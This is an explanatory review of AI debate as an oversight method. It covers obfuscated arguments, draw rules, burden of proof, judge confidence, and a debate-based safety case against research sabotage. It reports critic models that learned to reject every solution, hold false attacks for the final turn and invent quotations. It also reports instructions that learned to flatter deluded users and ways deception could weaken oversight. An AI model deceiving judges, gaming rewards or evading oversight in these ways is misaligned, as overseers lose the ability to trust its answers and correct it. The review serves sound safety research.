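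One reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* was more hopeful. They agreed that "I learnt this from many examples" is a central kind of argument, but suspected that a liar would soon contradict itself even in translation. A debater who falsely insists that a word means "market" has to explain why ships keep arriving there. This might work for common words, which appear in many contexts, but it is less promising for rare phrases or for subjects where wrong answers have few visible consequences.

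### Arguments that only the debaters can trust

A debater may also have a complete argument and be able to find any flaw in it, but have no way to convince the judge of that ability. Brown-Cohen and Irving compare an obfuscated argument to a change to a program that puts all the logic into one giant function. A reviewer expects bugs but can't say where they are, and the programmer probably doesn't know either. Another function could be just as long but work, and both debaters could understand it so well that either would find a bug, if there were one, 95 per cent of the time.

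A judge who knew that the debaters would probably find any bug in a long function could trust the function after they searched and found none. But a judge who can't program can't tell from the code whether this is true. The judge could test the debaters by planting bugs, but someone who can't program can plant only crude ones, for example by deleting a line, and a debater who finds those might still miss a subtle mistake.

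### How often experts know more than they can show

Barnes and Christiano claim that experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident of an answer in many more situations than those in which they could write a convincing argument for it. They call an argument convincing if an expert can write it in a reasonable time, it supports the answer with 90 per cent confidence, and a layperson can understand and verify every step.

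As in the physics debates, experts have concepts that a layperson lacks, and they trust those concepts partly because of their experience. The translator in the example above has both concepts and experience that the judge lacks.

The claim is an impression, and Barnes and Christiano do not measure the gap. Their evidence came mostly from the physics debates, and in 2025 Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters might not have used the right tactics and could perhaps have built sturdier arguments from independent lines of evidence. If so, better debaters would recover some of the answers that seemed lost in 2020, though better tactics would not help a translator whose evidence consists of a thousand weak hints.

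### Consequences that the model foresees

These losses matter most when a model recommends a plan. If it recommends the plan because of its consequences, Barnes and Christiano want it to tell people those consequences. They are concerned with a model that predicts both what a dangerous action will lead to and that people would object. A supervisor with all of the model's knowledge could foresee the same outcome and train the model not to make such plans.

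Barnes described to Filan how a debate should reveal a model's real reason for proposing a plan. One copy of the model proposes the plan and claims that it has good consequences. The other copy, acting as critic, replies that the real reason for the plan is to give the model a lot of power. If the critic can substantiate the charge, the supervisor penalises the plan. If the critic can't, and the plan otherwise looks good, the supervisor accepts the plan.

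Suppose the plan is to reorganise a company's computer accounts. The critic has learned from thousands of similar networks that this arrangement usually ends with one account controlling the rest, but it can't say which step will cause that. It has the same difficulty as the translator, so the supervisor approves the plan. Losing an answer is often harmless because people can do without it, but here the lost answer is a warning, and without it people carry out the plan.

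Barnes was less sure that supervisors need to know everything a model knows. She told Filan she hoped they didn't, but that it would be scary for a model to have that kind of advantage over its supervisors.

### Can models generalise from the questions people can check?

Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions lack a checkable argument, but this is unsettled. Brown-Cohen and Irving write that they have not resolved whether most questions have the stable arguments their protocol needs. In the comments, Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down.

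She saw two reasons for hope. The first is that the problem may rarely arise in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because most of what debaters know can be supported by a compact, stable argument. The second is that researchers may find a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw. Such a protocol would recover the long function that its programmers really understand, but not knowledge for which there is no argument humans can understand.

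Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, asked Barnes why she didn't think the new result mattered more, since obfuscated arguments now threatened only completeness. She replied that she had always seen them as a completeness problem.

Pfau was also less worried about questions without a checkable argument. His experience with current models led him to expect that language models would keep generalising usefully to looser questions, such as which experiment to run next, from subjects where people can verify answers. The practical value of debate would then depend on how much effort it takes to make that generalisation more reliable. On this view, debate has to train honesty on questions with checkable arguments but doesn't have to settle the rest itself.

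On questions people can answer, a model can earn the same reward by saying what it believes or by saying what a person would say. *Imitative Generalisation* warns that a model may learn to give human-like answers even when it knows better. If the people who supply the answers make mistakes, imitating them earns more reward than telling the truth. For example, if they are wrong about 20 of 1,000 training questions, a model that always knows and tells the truth scores 980, while one that predicts their answers perfectly scores 1,000.

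Pfau's experience with models is evidence that generalisation is often useful, but it can't easily distinguish these two habits. People usually judge for themselves whether an answer is useful, and both habits produce answers they would accept. The habits lead to different answers on exactly the questions that are lost when debate allows only checkable arguments.

Pfau proposed a way to study how often stable arguments exist for questions of taste. The debaters see a textbook's proof of theorem X, which the judge can't see, and argue about whether it uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater may present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in that argument. Irving added that the debaters must know the answers to the sub-claims. Without that condition, one could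 rewrite any question as values of a polynomial over a finite field, which would supply plenty of independent evidence that nobody could calculate.

Irving thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. Barnes also wanted to measure success by whether the judge gets the right answer very reliably, rather than by whether debate beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin.

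### Should the theory be about learning?

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems' main advantage over people is what they learn from many cases, not the greater computing ability that the theory of oversight usually assumes. No computer, however intelligent, is likely to solve the hardest cases of the hardest problems efficiently. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to do so, it has probably learned something about the cases that nature produces. If that is right, a debate that excludes knowledge from many cases may lose most of what AI systems know and people don't.

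Lechner and colleagues also object that a winning strategy can exist without a model ever finding it. They therefore treat debate as a learning problem. In each round, one debater proposes an answer to a new question, the two debaters exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters don't know in advance how the judge decides, and they never see the true answer. Lechner and colleagues measure success by how few wrong answers the debaters propose.

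Under these rules, competition can't always teach honesty. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which opposing debaters can't learn the right answers at all, but cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments based on what the verdict will reveal rather than on their chance of winning.

Wrong verdicts do more damage here than in ordinary learning. For any constant d above 1, a learner can master some problems with d mistakes if the judge is always right, but if the judge errs in k rounds, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to dk on those problems. If d were 20, the constant of proportionality were 1, and the judge erred in 100 of 10,000 rounds, the learner would make 2,000 mistakes. That is an error rate of 20 per cent, although the judge is wrong only 1 per cent of the time. In standard online learning,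 where the learner sees the labels, the error rate would approach 1 per cent over time.

These are worst cases, and the theory doesn't recover the lost questions. It assumes that the judge would reach the right answer to every question if both sides argued as well as possible. That assumption fails for a translation that no argument can establish. Under the theory, debate could also lose questions that have a checkable argument, if debaters never learn to argue them correctly.

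### Imitative generalisation

Barnes and Christiano proposed a complement to debate that deals directly with knowledge from data. Christiano called it "learning the prior", and Barnes called it imitative generalisation. Developers extract the patterns in the data once, in a form that people can read, and let people apply them, instead of asking a model to justify a pattern in every debate.

Suppose developers have labelled photographs of dogs in which every husky stands on snow, and want to label new photographs in which some stand on grass. Their human labellers know what dogs are but not what a husky is. The method has four steps:

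1. Search for a set of written instructions, z, for labelling the photographs.
2. Score each z by how plausible people find it in advance and how well its instructions account for the known labels.
3. Give the best z to people and have them label some of the new photographs.
4. Train a model to imitate those labels.

The score in the second step is ln P(z) + Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z), where P(z) is the probability people assign to the instructions z before seeing the data, and the sum covers every photograph xᵢ with its label yᵢ. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with a lot of white at the bottom" fit the old photographs equally well. If people find the second rule 1,000 times less plausible, it scores 6.9 lower, and the search selects the first. An ordinary network's training doesn't include this penalty, so the network may well learn to detect snow. Models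 would imitate people's judgments of plausibility, because nobody could rate every candidate.

In a debate, the debaters would consult z instead of the training data. If one physicist says that arguments from energy usually work better than arguments from forces, the debaters can look that claim up in z. If z contained everything a model had learned, it would be far too long to read, so people would use debate, or help from other models, to find the relevant part.

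The hardest problem is how to write z. Barnes told Filan that putting everything AlphaFold knows into text would be horribly inefficient, and that people wouldn't understand the result. "Copy the output of this big neural network" would be a very successful z, but it brings back the original problem unless people rate it as very implausible. Barnes suggested instead a network with notes on what each part detects. But someone could label a snow detector "husky", and it would fit the old photographs perfectly, so people would have to notice that nothing about ears or fur fed into it.

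Barnes described imitative generalisation in 2021 as more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and by April of that year she had told Filan that she wasn't working on it. Little work seems to have followed under that name. The closest recent work is Caleb Biddulph's post *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026). A reader of the post noted the similarity and called imitative generalisation promising in theory but underspecified, and knew of no experiments on it.

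Biddulph's team used one language model to rewrite another's instructions until the second model earned more reward. The second model's weights didn't change, so whatever it learned had to appear in the instructions. In one test, which rewarded agreeing with the delusions of trusting users, the final instructions explained in plain English how to recognise such users and what to tell them. The search selected instructions only by reward, whereas imitative generalisation would also have counted how reasonable the instructions seemed to people. Biddulph's team instead had a model delete the objectionable parts afterwards. This reduced the bad behaviour, although leftover phrases sometimes still caused some of it.

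In two of the three tests, no set of instructions earned as much reward as ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. Examples from a model trained that way narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Biddulph suggests that some strategies may be inherently hard to put into words. The tests used multiple-choice questions, chat replies and word games, which should be much easier to describe than protein folding.

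## Should a debate be able to end without a verdict?

A judge can't settle a debate on evidence that no permitted argument can convey, such as the thousand weak hints a translator might rely on. Even then, the 2019 rules required the judge to name a winner. Developers could instead allow a draw, which would mean the debate had not settled the question.

The effect of a draw depends on how people use the result. In training, the reward has to be a number, so developers must decide what number a draw gets. A person who wants advice can learn that the question is still open. But if an action needs permission from a debate, somebody has to decide beforehand whether a draw allows or blocks it.

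Some systems already allow verdicts other than one winner and one loser. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), an AI adjudicator considers each challenge and its reply, then finds the challenge valid, the reply valid, or the matter unresolved. Elasky and colleagues let their AI judges call both debaters right or both wrong, with a confidence between 50 and 100 per cent. In one debate about a programming problem, the judge called both wrong with 70 per cent confidence. Calling both wrong is still a verdict on the two answers, whereas "unresolved" leaves open which answer is right.

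### How much a draw is worth in training

Barnes and colleagues worried in 2020 that a dishonest debater might aim for a draw by delaying the debate or creating confusion. An obfuscated argument would be one way to get a draw.

Suppose a proposer defends an answer and an opponent attacks it, and a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0. Assume that the proposer wins if the answer is true and loses if it is false, unless one of the debaters forces a draw.

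| Reward for a draw | Proposer who obfuscates a false answer | Proposer of a true answer | Opponent who forces a draw against a true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 each | 0.5 instead of 0 | 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.5 instead of 0 |
| Proposer 0, opponent 1 | 0 either way | 0 instead of 1 | 1 instead of 0 |
| 0 each | 0 either way | 0 instead of 1 | 0 either way |
| Proposer 1, opponent 0 | 1 instead of 0 | 1 either way | 0 either way |

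If a draw gives each side 0.5, a debater who would otherwise certainly lose can score 0.5 by obfuscating, so training rewards obfuscation. The same happens without an official draw if a confused judge picks a winner at random. The last row is the 2019 default for unrefuted arguments.

Giving the proposer 0 for a draw removes the reward for obfuscating a false answer. But if the opponent gets 1, an opponent who can force a draw gets the full reward even against a true answer. Giving both sides 0 removes the opponent's incentive to force a draw, although a proposer with a true answer still gets 0 when one occurs. An honest opponent who refuses to accept an obfuscated argument then scores no higher than one who concedes.

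The best payment depends on who is better at forcing draws. Let t be the share of true answers against which opponents can force a draw, f the share of false answers for which proposers can, and d the proposer's reward for a draw. A true answer earns 1 − t + td on average and a false one earns fd, so the advantage of telling the truth is

(1 − t) + d(t − f).

If proposers can force a draw on 90 per cent of false answers and opponents on 60 per cent of true ones, and the honest debater wins the rest, a proposer's expected score is 0.40 higher for a true answer than for a false one when a win scores 1 and a draw or loss scores 0. The difference falls to 0.25 if a draw scores 0.5. If the two percentages are swapped, the differences are 0.10 and 0.25, so scoring a draw as 0.5 gives the stronger incentive to tell the truth. Nobody seems to have measured how often trained debaters can force a draw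 in either case.

Giving no reward for a draw also helps when the proposer doesn't know the answer. Developers could give a reward of 0.1 for admitting this, which is more than a false answer would earn if it could at best lead to a draw. If a draw earned 0.5 and obfuscation worked 90 per cent of the time, a false answer would earn 0.45 on average, and the reward for admitting ignorance would have to be higher than that.

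Developers can't avoid choosing a reward for draws by leaving drawn debates out of training. Reinforcement learning methods commonly compare each reward with the expected reward. Leaving out a debate has about the same effect as giving exactly the expected reward, so a debater that was expected to lose is better off than if it had lost.

### Who has to prove the case

Any rule for draws gives one side the burden of proof. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers put part of this burden on the proposer in their instructions to the AI judge. A proposer who solves a mathematics problem may use standard undergraduate results without proof. If the solution relies on a more advanced theorem, the proposer must prove that theorem in full, or the judge must mark the solution incorrect. The instructions warn that the proposer may cite results that don't exist.

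This default stops a proposer from winning with an invented theorem, but a correct solution also loses if it uses a real theorem whose proof is too long to include. The verdict "incorrect" therefore covers both false and unproven answers. That may be acceptable as a training reward, but a person who read the verdict as advice would wrongly conclude that the correct solution was false.

When a debate is used for advice, it also helps to know why it ended in a draw. A reader of the 2020 write-up pointed out that some disputes, such as whether viruses are alive, persist because they depend on a vague definition. A draw can show that the question needs rewording. But the same reader warned that allowing ties might produce many uninformative ones, so that people would change their minds only about easy questions. And someone asking which of two actions is right still has to choose one after a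 draw.

When a debate about whether to permit an action ends in a draw, the obvious default is not to act, but this is better only if waiting would do less damage on average than acting. Suppose a flawed plan would do 100 units of damage, a sound one would do none, and waiting would do W. If a draw leaves the supervisor thinking the plan is as likely to be flawed as sound, going ahead would do 50 units of damage on average, so waiting is better only if W is less than 50. A company can easily postpone a routine software update, but it may not be able to postpone a repair to a security hole that attackers are already using, and an attacker would benefit if the debate about that repair ended in a draw.

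The wording of the question can also reverse the default. If the debate is about whether to shut down a server that is behaving strangely, not acting leaves it running. If the debate is about whether the server may continue to run, withholding permission shuts it down. The evidence and the debaters' abilities are the same in both cases, but the burden of proof moves from those who want to shut the server down to those who want to keep it running.

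### Coverage and error

A system that may decline to answer can be measured by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its error rate, the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose one debate system answers 900 of 1,000 questions and gets 90 wrong, while another answers 50 and gets one wrong. The second has the lower error rate, 2 per cent rather than 10, but it gives 49 correct answers while the first gives 810. The error rate means little without coverage, because a system that never answered would make no errors.

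The error rate has to be a share of the answers given. If a system answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets five wrong, it is wrong on only 0.5 per cent of all the questions, but someone who relies on its answers will be wrong 5 per cent of the time.

Even together, the two numbers don't show which questions a system leaves unanswered. A system could have 90 per cent coverage overall but fail to answer every question whose true answer needs a long argument. Developers would have to report coverage separately for such questions to show how many of them a rule about draws leaves unanswered.

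A judge may also decline to give a verdict when the evidence is sufficient. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examines cases in which an AI fact-checking system had all the necessary evidence but its judge answered "not enough information". In some of them, the evidence showed that a claim came from a satirical or invented news site. The human annotators had counted the claim as refuted, but the judge's stated reason for not doing so was that the passages did not discuss the event itself. In others, checking a percentage required dividing one number by another, and the judge didn't do the division. A tentative reading of 15 such cases is that the judge had a stricter standard of proof than the annotators.

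Safeguards can add to these refusals. In five cases, the judge reasoned to the right verdict but recorded the opposite one. An automatic check detected the contradiction but could only withhold the verdict. A check that recomputed the verdict from the judge's own assessment of the passages would have got all five right.

### What judges' confidence reveals

One way to decide when to withhold a verdict is to ask how confident the judge is. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports how confident human judges were. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies and scientific discoveries, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns each, with up to 100 words per turn. Judges without expertise in these subjects chose a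 statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after the debate.

After debate, 61.3 per cent of the pooled judgments were right. Among those with a confidence of at least 75, 74.0 per cent were right. Raising the threshold to 85 increased this only to 75.0 per cent, and 27.6 per cent of the judgments met that threshold.

For every 1,000 judgments, a threshold of 85 would therefore keep 207 right ones and 69 wrong ones, and discard 406 right ones and 318 wrong ones. If a right answer scores 1 and no answer scores 0, this threshold is better than accepting every judgment only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.3. If the penalty is more than 3, it would be better to discard the confident judgments too. Confidence is useful for advice on moderately risky decisions, but it is not enough to permit a dangerous action.

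Judges can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. When a single AI system argued for one of the statements, judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while their accuracy fell from 51 to 49 per cent. Discussion between judges after a debate raised their average confidence from 66 to 71, while accuracy stayed at about 62 per cent.

A confidence threshold can fail completely when all the judges share a mistake. The researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 judges to reason from a false belief about the general topic, and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. After the debates, the judges were right only 8 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 80. This result doesn't show how often a model would be this overconfident without those instructions.

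Agreement between judges is another possible signal, but it depends on whether the judges have already discussed the case. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports on a panel of AI judges that could discuss their decisions. In a version with six judges and 298 cases, the panel was unanimous in 55.4 per cent of cases before discussion and in 95.3 per cent after one round. Accuracy hardly changed, and every wrong decision became unanimous.

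Asking the judges to reconsider, without showing them anyone else's view, produced about 80 per cent of the increase in agreement, so most of this convergence did not come from persuasion. A rule that allowed an answer only when the panel was unanimous would therefore have to use the judges' first, independent votes, because after one round it would allow an answer to almost every question, with about the same accuracy as before.

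None of these experiments tested obfuscated arguments. The technology debates were about short factual questions, which the researchers acknowledge involved little multi-step reasoning. An obfuscated argument could well leave the judge more confident than an ordinary false argument would, since almost every step the judge looks at is correct.

### Statistical rules for refusing and deferring

Developers can set an acceptable error rate and use it to work out when the judge should refuse to accept a claim, instead of relying on the judge's feeling of confidence. In the protocol from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a person checks details of a claim that one AI system defends. The person accepts the claim once passed checks have provided a set amount of evidence, and rejects it if a check fails or the time for checking runs out. The person therefore rejects the claim by default,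 and doesn't have to find a flaw to do so.

The method needs a known minimum chance that each check will expose a false claim. For a conference timetable, choosing at random which speaker or room to check could provide that minimum. As with random checks of an argument's steps, if the chance is at least 10 per cent per check and the person never overlooks a conflict, a false claim has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 29 checks.

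Every further check also gives a true claim another chance to fail, because the AI system may answer badly or the person may make a mistake. If a true claim passes each check 99 per cent of the time, it passes all 29 checks about 75 per cent of the time. If each check has only a 2 per cent chance of exposing a false claim, the person needs 149 checks, and a true claim passes all of them 22 per cent of the time. Catching one flaw in 1,000 steps takes about 3,000 checks, and a true claim would almost certainly fail at least one of them.

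The researchers also ran simulations in which a second AI system did the checking in place of the person. On difficult science questions and other expert-level questions, the answers that the checking system accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. In two further tests, the checking system rejected most of the wrong answers that the other system deliberately defended.

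Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the threshold during use. An AI agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One option is always a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. A group of weaker overseers also rates every action. An action's penalty is the total difference between the overseers' ratings of it and their ratings of the baseline. The agent takes the action with the highest value of usefulness − λ × penalty, so a higher λ makes it more cautious.

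After each action, the method changes λ by η × (loss − α). The loss is 1 if the action broke a rule and 0 if it didn't, α is the acceptable share of actions that break a rule, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 5 per cent and η is 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and an action without one lowers it by 0.005, so 19 such actions offset one violation.

Overman and Bayati prove that if enough caution eventually prevents harm, the long-run share of violations will be no higher than α, even when an adversary chooses the situations. They tested the method on programming tasks, where weaker overseers had to restrain a stronger agent with harmful aims, and on text-based games that record unethical choices. Violation rates in both were close to the targets.

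The method doesn't use debate, and the tests did not include obfuscated arguments. It depends on learning after each action whether it did harm. If an obfuscated argument hides the harm, the recorded loss is 0 and λ falls, so the agent becomes less cautious after a successful deception. The proof also requires the baseline to be safe. If doing nothing causes harm, as with the security hole, more caution won't keep violations below the target.

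### Draws in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by inventing results. The argument has four parts:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
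2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit ε (epsilon).
4. At that error rate, the system can't do unacceptable harm.

The fourth part depends on how the company uses the system. One copy advises the researchers but can't run code. A second copy does research in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time. It then sends back a paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

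The safety case tolerates errors if a few of them can't cause a disaster. Since nobody knows which errors the debates will miss, it treats each one as the most harmful action available to the system. The developers have to show that sabotage would take at least Z bad actions and that the system can't take that many in one run. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate ε is 0.1 per cent and Z is 50. About ten bad actions would get through on average, well below 50. The calculation fails if a single action can do great harm, or if copies in different runs can coordinate.

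A debate can reasonably leave some questions unanswered, such as the unstable ones in prover-estimator debate, when people only want advice. If the AI adviser can't settle which experiment to run next, the researchers can decide for themselves.

In the data centre, by contrast, every action is supposed to go through a debate about whether it is the right next step. Suppose 2 per cent of the debates end in a draw and the agent goes ahead anyway. No debate has approved these 200 actions, so in the worst case all of them are bad. The possible number of bad actions then rises from about 10 to about 210, far above the 50 needed for sabotage. A draw is therefore harmless only if the agent doesn't take the action.

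Refusing every action whose debate ends in a draw restores the original limit but may stop the research. If a project needs 100 actions in a row and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of a draw, only 13 per cent of such projects will finish without one. Draws may also be common in this kind of work because, according to the sketch, research taste and research plans may be hard to defend step by step.

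The developers also have to decide how to treat draws in the final check of each paper. They would hold n debates about the paper and use it only if it came out as true in all of them. If a true paper has an independent 95 per cent chance of passing each debate, it passes ten debates about 60 per cent of the time. A false paper with a flaw that the critic finds half the time passes all ten about once in 1,000 times. But if no debater can find the flaw, the ten debates will probably all end the same way. The false paper then passes every time if an unrefuted paper counts as true, and never passes if a draw counts as a failure. Counting draws as failures also rejects any true paper that is equally hard to check.

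*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in other safety-critical industries. In those industries, a safety case is a tool for reducing hazards throughout a system's life, a purpose that rarely gets enough attention in AI safety cases. Draws are worth planning for in this way, because a rule against acting after a draw protects nobody if staff under pressure to finish a project routinely overrule it.

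If even one bad action would be unacceptable, the sketch suggests debating possible actions before the agent takes any of them. If a debate ended in a draw, the agent could drop that action and propose another. If 60 per cent of debates ended in a draw, five independent proposals would leave the agent without an approved action only 8 per cent of the time. But proposing more actions also gives harmful ones more chances to be approved. If debates approve 40 per cent of all proposals, and one proposal in 1,000 is harmful but approved anyway, one approved action in 400 is harmful.

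## Can a dishonest debater use these rules against true but complex arguments?

Most of these remedies let an honest debater respond to an argument whose flaw it can't find. It can object that the argument is too complex, ask for more support, or let the debate end in a draw that blocks a harmful action. A dishonest debater can use these same responses against a true argument.

Suppose an honest physicist faces a false argument of 60 steps. She says she has found no mistake, but the conclusion is wrong, so at least one step must be wrong too. A dishonest opponent of a true 60-step argument can say exactly the same thing. If the judge asks for a reason, both can offer an argument for the opposite conclusion, which the judge may also be unable to check in full. Barnes and Christiano call the two sides of their RSA-2048 example almost symmetrical, because the steps the judge checks are always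 correct in the true argument and almost always correct in the false one.

### How different can the two verdicts be?

This small difference limits any rule for reaching a verdict. The following bound applies a standard fact about probability and doesn't come from the debate literature.

Call everything the judge sees in a debate the judge's view. It includes the debaters' statements, their objections and the results of any checks. The view is partly random, because the judge may pick steps at random, so true and false arguments each produce a probability distribution over views. The total variation distance between two distributions, written ε here, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. "The judge accepts the argument" is such an event. Whatever rule the judge follows, the chance of accepting the true argument and the chance of accepting the false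 one therefore differ by at most ε. (If the rule involves a coin toss, the toss counts as part of the view.)

Suppose a true argument has 1,000 steps, and a false one looks the same but has one wrong step in a random place. The debaters say the same things about both, and the judge checks 50 different steps without error. The 50 steps leave out the wrong one 95 per cent of the time, and the judge then sees exactly what they would have seen with the true argument. So ε is 0.05, and a rule that accepts the true argument 90 per cent of the time accepts the false one at least 85 per cent of the time.

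Changing the burden of proof therefore raises or lowers both percentages together. To accept the true argument 90 per cent of the time and the false one at most 10 per cent, the judge needs an ε of at least 0.8, which means checking at least 800 steps. A judge who sometimes misjudges a step does no better, because errors only make the two arguments harder to tell apart.

The lower bound that Li and colleagues proved gives the same figure, since an argument with 1,000 necessary steps has a sensitivity of 1,000 and 50/1,000 is 0.05. The bound holds for every way of choosing the 50 questions. Their protocol avoids the symmetry by limiting how sensitive an argument may be, which excludes most arguments of this kind.

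The bound is weak when many steps are wrong, because random checks soon find one. It is also weak when the honest debater can point to the wrong step, because a dishonest debater attacking a true argument has no wrong step to point to. The symmetry holds only when wrong steps are rare, nobody can find them, and a dishonest debater can copy whatever the honest one does.

### Objecting whenever it pays

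Copying becomes a problem once the judge gives weight to objections about complexity. Suppose a model objects to the complexity of 90 per cent of false long arguments and 10 per cent of true ones. An objection then multiplies the odds that the argument is false by nine, so the judge should give it weight. But once the judge does, the model gets more reward by objecting to true arguments too. When it objects to 90 per cent of both kinds, an objection carries no information, and a judge who still trusts it will reject most true arguments.

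*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a similar change during training. One copy of a Gemini model proposed a solution to a mathematics problem, another copy criticised it, and a weaker model judged. The critic received the share of the reward that the proposer did not. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions and criticise only flaws that mattered. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. Instructing the critic to make the strongest case against every solution led to the same behaviour.

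The trained critic relied mainly on two kinds of criticism. The first, which convinced the judge, pointed out steps that the solution really had skipped or failed to justify. The second objected to ambiguous wording in the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex, and sometimes won some of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority. Correct solutions can also skip steps, so the first kind works against true answers as well as false ones.

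Asking for justification helps a dishonest debater even more if the rules penalize unchecked claims. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a win is worth 1 point and each unchecked claim loses 0.01. An opponent asks the defender to support ten claims, and each answer takes three further claims. The defender loses another 0.30, while the opponent has only had to write ten short questions. Developers could deduct 0.03 per question to even this out, but an honest debater would then lose points for asking a liar for missing evidence.

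A dishonest debater can also use up time by asking questions. In one of the free-text debates that Barnes and colleagues ran in 2019, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what uneven density meant and added a new question. A judge can't simply penalise requests for clarification, because honest debaters need to make them when a claim is ambiguous.

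### Saving the attack for the last turn

A critic who speaks last can also save a false criticism for the final turn, when the proposer can no longer explain to the judge why it is false. In 2019, Barnes and colleagues were already worried about advantages from moving first or last.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in which, according to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, critics saved their best objection for last. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses the experiment as concurrent work. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and they argued about the harder questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. In the shorter version, one copy proposed a solution and the other criticised it. In the longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again. Each turn was limited to 768 tokens (word fragments). The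 judge in the main runs was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. For comparison, the team also trained a proposer without a critic, once with rewards from the judge and once with rewards for matching the correct answer.

Proposals became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, both versions of debate did better than training on the judge's opinion alone and worse than training on the correct answers. When the judge was as strong as the debaters, the four methods gave similar results.

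In the longer version with the weak judge, the accuracy of the verdicts fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution emphatically as incomplete or short of a proof. In the longer version, it also learned to say at first that the solution seemed correct, then call it incorrect in the last turn. The published curves come from a single random seed, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

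Proposals improved even while the judge was rejecting correct ones. This was possible because reinforcement learning compares a model's attempts with one another, so correct attempts only need to receive more reward on average than wrong ones. Suppose a judge at first accepts 80 per cent of correct solutions and 40 per cent of wrong ones, and later only 10 and 3 per cent. Correct solutions still receive more reward on average, although the difference has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.07. If the critic learns to win every time, the difference disappears and the proposer has nothing to learn from.

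In early Google DeepMind experiments with no limit on the length of criticisms, the critic wrote more and more and won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The researchers think a critic will learn to manipulate the judge unless the rules restrain it. With limits of up to 150 words, debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for a proposer trained without a critic and 77.3 per cent for one trained on the correct answers. But the same limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake in a false argument.

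The researchers accept some dishonesty from the critic. Their post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer, so a false criticism does no harm if the proposer still learns to answer correctly. This reasoning doesn't extend to debates that people use for advice or for permission to act, because they need the verdict on a true argument to be right. It is also untested on long arguments, since competition problems have fairly short solutions. A critic that beat every long argument might teach the proposer to avoid questions that need one.

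### Staking points on an objection

A natural response is to make a debater stake some of its score on each objection and lose the stake if the objection is wrong. This works well for specific objections. When Google DeepMind's researchers weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, the critic routinely invented quotations from the proposer's solution. Software could compare each quotation with the solution and deduct points from the critic for every invention. The comparison would also give the judge new evidence that the particular criticism was false.

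The objection that there must be a flaw somewhere is much harder to settle. Suppose it wins the debate, and a win is worth 1. The judge then checks 50 of the 1,000 steps and takes a stake K from the objector if all 50 are correct. A dishonest objector to a true argument always loses the stake and ends with 1 − K. An honest objector to an argument with one false step loses the stake 95 per cent of the time and ends with 1 − 0.95K on average.

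With a stake of 1.02, the dishonest objector would lose 0.02 by objecting and the honest one would gain 0.03. If debaters knew whether the conclusion was true, only the honest one would object, so an objection would be evidence for the judge. Stakes can therefore avoid the bound in principle by making it unprofitable to copy the honest debater.

The stake works only if it is between 1 and about 1.05. Below that range everyone objects, and above it nobody does, so obfuscated arguments succeed again. If the judge wrongly rejects 1 per cent of true steps, the range moves to between 1.65 and 1.74. To set the stake, developers would have to know the judge's error rate and the value of a win very precisely. They could widen the range by paying a bounty for each flaw the judge finds, but that would also reward objectors for the judge's mistakes. Without such precise tuning, a stake on a general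 objection deters honest objectors almost as much as dishonest ones.

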